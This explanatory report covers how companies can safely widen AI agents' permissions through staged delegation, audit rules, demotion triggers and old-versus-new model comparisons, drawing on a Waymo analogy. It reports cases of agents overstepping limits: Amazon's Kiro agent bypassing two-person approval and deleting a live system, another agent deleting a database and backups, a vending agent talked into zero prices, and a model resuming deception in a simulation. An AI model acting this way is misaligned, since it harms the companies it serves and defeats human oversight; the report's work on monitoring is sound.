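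In its pilot, a company should count overreach separately from wrong answers. Someone has to compare the agent's log with the user's instruction, because the finished work won't show that the agent opened a private file while producing it. The pilot should include ordinary pressures, such as a slow approval process that the agent could bypass. An attempt at a forbidden action counts as overreach even if the software blocks it, since the agent may try something similar where no block exists.

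## How a narrow permission can be widened

A company that lets an agent act without review usually starts with a small part of the work. Suppose a wholesaler's agent pays invoices under $1,000 from regular domestic suppliers, and clerks approve all other payments. If this goes well, the wholesaler can add other kinds of invoices, raise the limit, let the agent work longer on its own, or check less of its work. Success with one of these changes is often weak evidence that the others will go well.

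An agent's record on domestic invoices is weak evidence of how well it will handle foreign ones, which may involve unfamiliar taxes and currencies. As with the Japanese filings mentioned earlier, a good overall error rate could hide poor results on foreign invoices. The wholesaler should therefore test the agent on each new kind of invoice and keep a separate count of errors for that kind after release.

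The agent's error rate may stay the same as invoices get larger, but the wholesaler can tolerate fewer errors. Suppose a $10 review catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the full amount of the invoice. For $500 invoices, skipping the review saves money if the agent's error rate is below 2.5%. For $50,000 invoices, the rate has to be below 0.025%, and showing that would take about 12,000 error-free invoices. A good record can justify raising the limit from $1,000 to $2,000, but very large payments will need approval for a long time.

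Longer runs give errors more chances to build up and can push an early instruction out of the agent's memory, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. A company should therefore test the agent on runs as long as the ones it plans to allow.

Before reducing checks, the company has to measure how often the agent's proposals are wrong, including the errors that reviewers correct. If the agent gets 5% of payments wrong and clerks correct four out of five errors, only 1% of payments go out wrong, but 5% would without the clerks.

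Some software teams have allowed much longer runs while keeping other limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. But he still reviews the comments it writes on colleagues' code before they go out. At another company, an engineer checks every action by hand when the agent works on live systems. Anthropic published these accounts from satisfied customers to promote its product, and they don't show how often long runs go wrong.

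### From parallel work to exceptions

The wholesaler could hand over its invoices in four stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do | What the company should find out before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Processes every invoice, but nothing takes effect | Process the same invoices as usual | How often the agent is wrong on each kind of invoice |
| Drafts | Prepares each payment | Approve or correct it | The error rate before corrections; how many planted errors the clerks catch |
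| Partial release | Pays listed kinds of invoices, up to a daily loss cap | Approve the rest; audit a sample | Whether errors stay within the tolerance; whether the agent escalates what it should |
| Exceptions only | Pays everything except listed exceptions | Decide the exceptions; audit a sample | |

Having the agent work in parallel with the clerks saves no time, but it can't do any harm. It also reveals the clerks' errors, if someone rechecks both answers whenever they differ. It can't show how suppliers will respond to the agent, because nothing the agent does reaches them.

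The step to the last stage is riskier than it looks because it lets the agent pay kinds of invoices that nobody anticipated. During partial release, these go to a clerk because the wholesaler lists what the agent may pay, whereas in the last stage it lists only the exceptions. Before taking this step, the wholesaler should check several months of escalated cases for kinds of invoices missing from its list of exceptions.

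### HAIF's rules for moving up and down

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes detailed rules for moving between stages like these. HAIF, the Human–AI Integration Framework, has four tiers. In Tier 1, a person does the work with an AI's help. In Tier 2, the AI does the work and a person reviews all of it before delivery. In Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards. In Tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and run periodic audits.

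A task's tier depends on how clearly it is defined, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error could do, and how well the AI has already done that type of task. HAIF keeps a task at Tier 2 or below if an error could do serious legal, financial or physical harm, however good the AI's record.

The team keeps a delegation registry that lists each delegated task with its tier, the reason for that tier and the AI's past performance. A named person is accountable for every output, even in Tier 4, where that person might only confirm that the monitoring worked.

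Before each promotion, an AI has to spend at least three work cycles in Tier 1, five in Tier 2 and eight in Tier 3, with an error rate below the tier's threshold and no critical errors. It is demoted immediately after a critical error, after two cycles in a row above the error threshold, or when the team no longer has enough time to check the work. Any team member can trigger a demotion without approval. Bara wants promotion to be slower than demotion because organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and more.

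Bara has not tested HAIF in the field. The paper illustrates it with an invented software team and describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates. Counting cycles is also a weak substitute for counting cases. If a team completes ten outputs in each of eight cycles and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3.7%. A company that adopts HAIF should therefore also set a minimum number of graded cases.

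### An audit rule for withdrawing permission

Suppose the agent now pays 10,000 invoices a month without review, and the wholesaler audits a random 500 of them against a 2% tolerance. If the true error rate is exactly 2%, the audit will find ten errors on average, but the number will vary by chance. If the wholesaler withdrew permission whenever it found more than ten, it would do so in 42% of months, even though the agent was within the tolerance.

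A better rule is to withdraw permission at 16 or more errors. The table shows how often that would happen, calculated with the Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events.

| True error rate | Errors expected in the audit | Chance of finding 16 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | Less than 0.01% |
| 2% | 10 | 5% |
| 3% | 15 | 43% |
| 4% | 20 | 84% |

The rule almost never penalises a good agent, and it usually catches a doubling of the error rate within a month. Smaller rises take longer to catch, and an agent with a 3% error rate has an 18% chance of passing three monthly audits in a row. HAIF suggests starting with a sample of 20%, which here would be 2,000 invoices. If the wholesaler used that sample and withdrew permission at 51 errors, it would catch a rise to 3% in about 89% of months, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

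The number of cases audited matters more than the percentage. A small firm that audits 20% of its 200 monthly invoices checks only 40. It would expect to find 0.8 errors at a 2% error rate and 1.6 at 4%, so it can't tell the two rates apart from one month's audit. It would have to combine several months of audits or keep reviewing every invoice.

The wholesaler can withdraw permission as soon as it finds the 16th error, rather than waiting until the end of the month. If it spreads the audits evenly, this will take about 24 days on average when the error rate is 4%, and about five days when it is 20%. It should suspend the permission at once after a single critical error, such as a payment to a fraudster.

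Auditors miss errors too. If they catch 80% of them, a true error rate of 4% produces 16 recorded errors on average, and the rule is triggered in 53% of months. Lowering the trigger to 13 recorded errors raises this to 81%, with false alarms in about 6% of months. To set the trigger, the company needs to know what share of errors its auditors catch, which it can measure by planting errors.

If the wholesaler withdraws permission, the agent goes back to drafting payments for a person to approve. At two minutes per invoice and $45 an hour, approving 10,000 payments a month would cost $15,000. After an alarm, the wholesaler could therefore require approval only while it grades another 500 recent payments. The grading would cost about $750, and the wholesaler could restore permission if this second sample has few errors.

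### Why a good record may stop applying

An audit detects a decline only after it has begun, but companies can anticipate some causes, most obviously a new model or a change to the agent's instructions. A full new pilot would be slow, but the wholesaler can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past invoices and grade only those on which they differ. When the versions agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those invoices don't affect the difference between their error rates.

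Suppose the two versions differ on 300 invoices. The old one is right on 180, the new one is right on 110, and both are wrong on 10. The new version makes 70 more errors in 10,000 invoices, so its error rate is 0.7 percentage points higher. If the old version's rate was 1.5%, the new one's would be 2.2%, which exceeds the 2% tolerance. The wholesaler should also check both versions' logs for unauthorised actions, because a model can get more answers right while taking more of these actions.

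The mix of cases can change even if the agent doesn't. Each month, the wholesaler can compare the share of each kind of invoice with its share in the pilot, and require approval again for any kind that was rare in the pilot but has become common.

Suppliers and customers may also learn how the agent behaves. Once a dishonest supplier discovers that nobody reads invoices under $1,000, it can split a false $3,000 charge into four invoices of $750. A pilot wouldn't reveal this, because the supplier had no reason to split invoices before the limit existed. An increase in invoices just below the limit is a warning sign.

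*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Claude agent that ran a vending business. Over three weeks, customers in an office learned to exploit the agent, repeatedly persuading it to cut prices and give away stock. It eventually set prices to zero, and the business went broke.

### Keeping people in practice

If the agent handles 95% of 10,000 invoices, clerks see only the 500 hardest. New clerks never learn what an ordinary invoice looks like, and experienced ones may slowly lose their speed and judgment. Bara calls this the dependency trap and argues that reviewers' detection rate can fall over months without anyone noticing.

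The evidence is better for lapses of attention than for loss of skill. Wang and colleagues describe the fatal trip of a Tesla driver who had regularly used Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, for months. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The driver had stopped supervising, but this doesn't show he had become worse at driving. Only five of the 54 incidents Wang and colleagues classed as unhealthy dependency involved highly autonomous agents. Most of the others concerned emotional attachment to chatbots.

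A company can plant the same kinds of errors every six months and compare detection rates to find out whether its staff are losing skill. The test should include some clerks who still process ordinary invoices, because a fall in detection among all clerks might only mean that the planted errors had become harder to spot.

HAIF's remedy is regular periods in which people do the work without AI. The wholesaler could combine this with its audit by having clerks process the 500 sampled invoices without seeing the agent's answers. This would also keep those answers from influencing the audit, but at six minutes per invoice instead of two, it would cost $2,250 a month instead of $750.

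### When authority spreads by accident

An agent's authority can widen without anyone deciding it should. Wang and colleagues studied 695 publicly reported incidents and found 44 in which permission granted for one purpose had extended to other purposes. The count doesn't show how common the problem is, because companies can keep many such incidents private.

In December 2025, Amazon assigned its Kiro coding agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass Amazon's rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the system it was working on, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

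In another case, a coding agent used an access token that a company had issued for managing internet domain names. The token also allowed deletions, and the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Before giving an agent a credential, a company therefore has to check everything the credential allows, including actions unrelated to its purpose.

An agent should have its own login instead of an employee's, and each permission should specify a task and an expiry date. Suppose the wholesaler gives its agent access to staff bank details in March to sort out expense claims. If that access expires in April, the agent can't use it in October while preparing a report on suppliers. The delegation registry can record these dates, but separate software has to enforce them.

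A long record without incidents doesn't remove this risk. The agent may never have used its extra access, or never had a task in which that access could do harm. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn against treating uneventful operation as a safeguard. Renewing a permission should require someone to confirm that the agent still needs it.

### What driverless cars show

Waymo has widened its driverless taxi service one area at a time. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024. Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) reports that the company tested freeway rides with employees and their guests for more than a year before offering them to some paying riders in November 2025.

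Waymo reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 per million for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure covers only surface streets, so the comparison doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo had no driverless freeway service during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes human drivers report to the police (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

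Waymo's freeway service had a problem that didn't show up in crash rates. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report describing more than a dozen drives into closed construction zones. It resumed them later in the year. On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

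On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including outside California, but kept its service on other streets. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. To return, it has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

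Companies can copy several parts of this. Because the permission was divided by type of road, the regulator could withdraw one part without ending the service. Waymo's return to human drivers on freeways resembles a demotion from partial release to supervised work. The regulator also acted on dangerous behaviour before it had caused an injury. A company should likewise act when an agent tries to exceed its permission, even if software blocks the attempt. The fixes after the May pause hadn't solved the problem, so a company should test a repaired agent on cases like the ones it got wrong before restoring its permission.

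The comparison is weaker in other respects. A freeway has a clear boundary, but an agent may not recognise that an invoice falls outside its permission. Waymo has to report crashes to a federal regulator, and researchers could compare its record with 222 billion miles of human driving. Few companies report their agents' errors to anyone, and many don't know how often their clerks are wrong. People also notice a crash immediately, while an overpayment may go unnoticed for months. Waymo controls its own software and approves each release separately, whereas a company that rents a model depends on its provider's schedule for updates.

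The wholesaler may be able to widen its agent's permission faster than Waymo did, because it can run the agent in parallel with clerks at no risk and can recover many mistaken payments.

### How fast to widen

Some argue that a company should widen an agent's permissions only as evidence from the company's own work accumulates. Others argue that models improve so quickly that old records and limits are soon obsolete. They say a company that spends eight months testing an agent learns about a model that better ones have already replaced, and meanwhile pays people to look for errors that newer models no longer make.

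Under HAIF's promotion rules, an AI reviewed in two-week cycles needs at least 16 weeks to reach Tier 3 and 32 weeks to reach Tier 4. If a company adopted a new model every three months and started again at Tier 1 each time, it would never get past full review. Bara responds to the criticism that HAIF will become obsolete by saying that it doesn't fix which tasks an AI can do, and that tiers change with the evidence. That is true in principle, but the minimum number of cycles still delays promotion for a clearly better model.

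Supporters of steady widening can point out that a model may improve on average without improving on every task. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 resumed some of the deceptive behaviour that its predecessor had dropped. Some limits also have little to do with the model's ability. A daily loss cap protects against fraud and stolen credentials as well as the agent's mistakes, so a better model is only a partial reason to raise it.

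The two sides could agree on much of this by running the old and new models on the same past cases. Grading the results takes a few days, compared with months of waiting, and the new model can then have the old one's permission for the kinds of work where it makes no more errors. This comparison doesn't justify a wider permission for work that neither model has done.

The remaining disagreement depends on how often new models make things worse. Suppose the wholesaler could require approval for one month after each upgrade, at a cost of $15,000. If one upgrade in ten raised the error rate by two percentage points, that upgrade would cause 200 extra errors in the month, or an average of 20 per upgrade. Assuming clerks caught them all, the month of approval would be worthwhile if each error cost more than $750. If only one upgrade in 100 raised the error rate that much, each error would have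 to cost more than $7,500.

Companies could settle the question by pooling results from many upgrades. For each upgrade, they would record the old and new models' error rates on each kind of work, any overreach, and whether the provider's benchmark scores had predicted the change. If 59 upgrades chosen at random produced no serious decline, the companies could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar upgrades would cause one. At one upgrade every three months, a single company would need more than a decade to collect that many, but 20 companies using different models could do it in less than a year.
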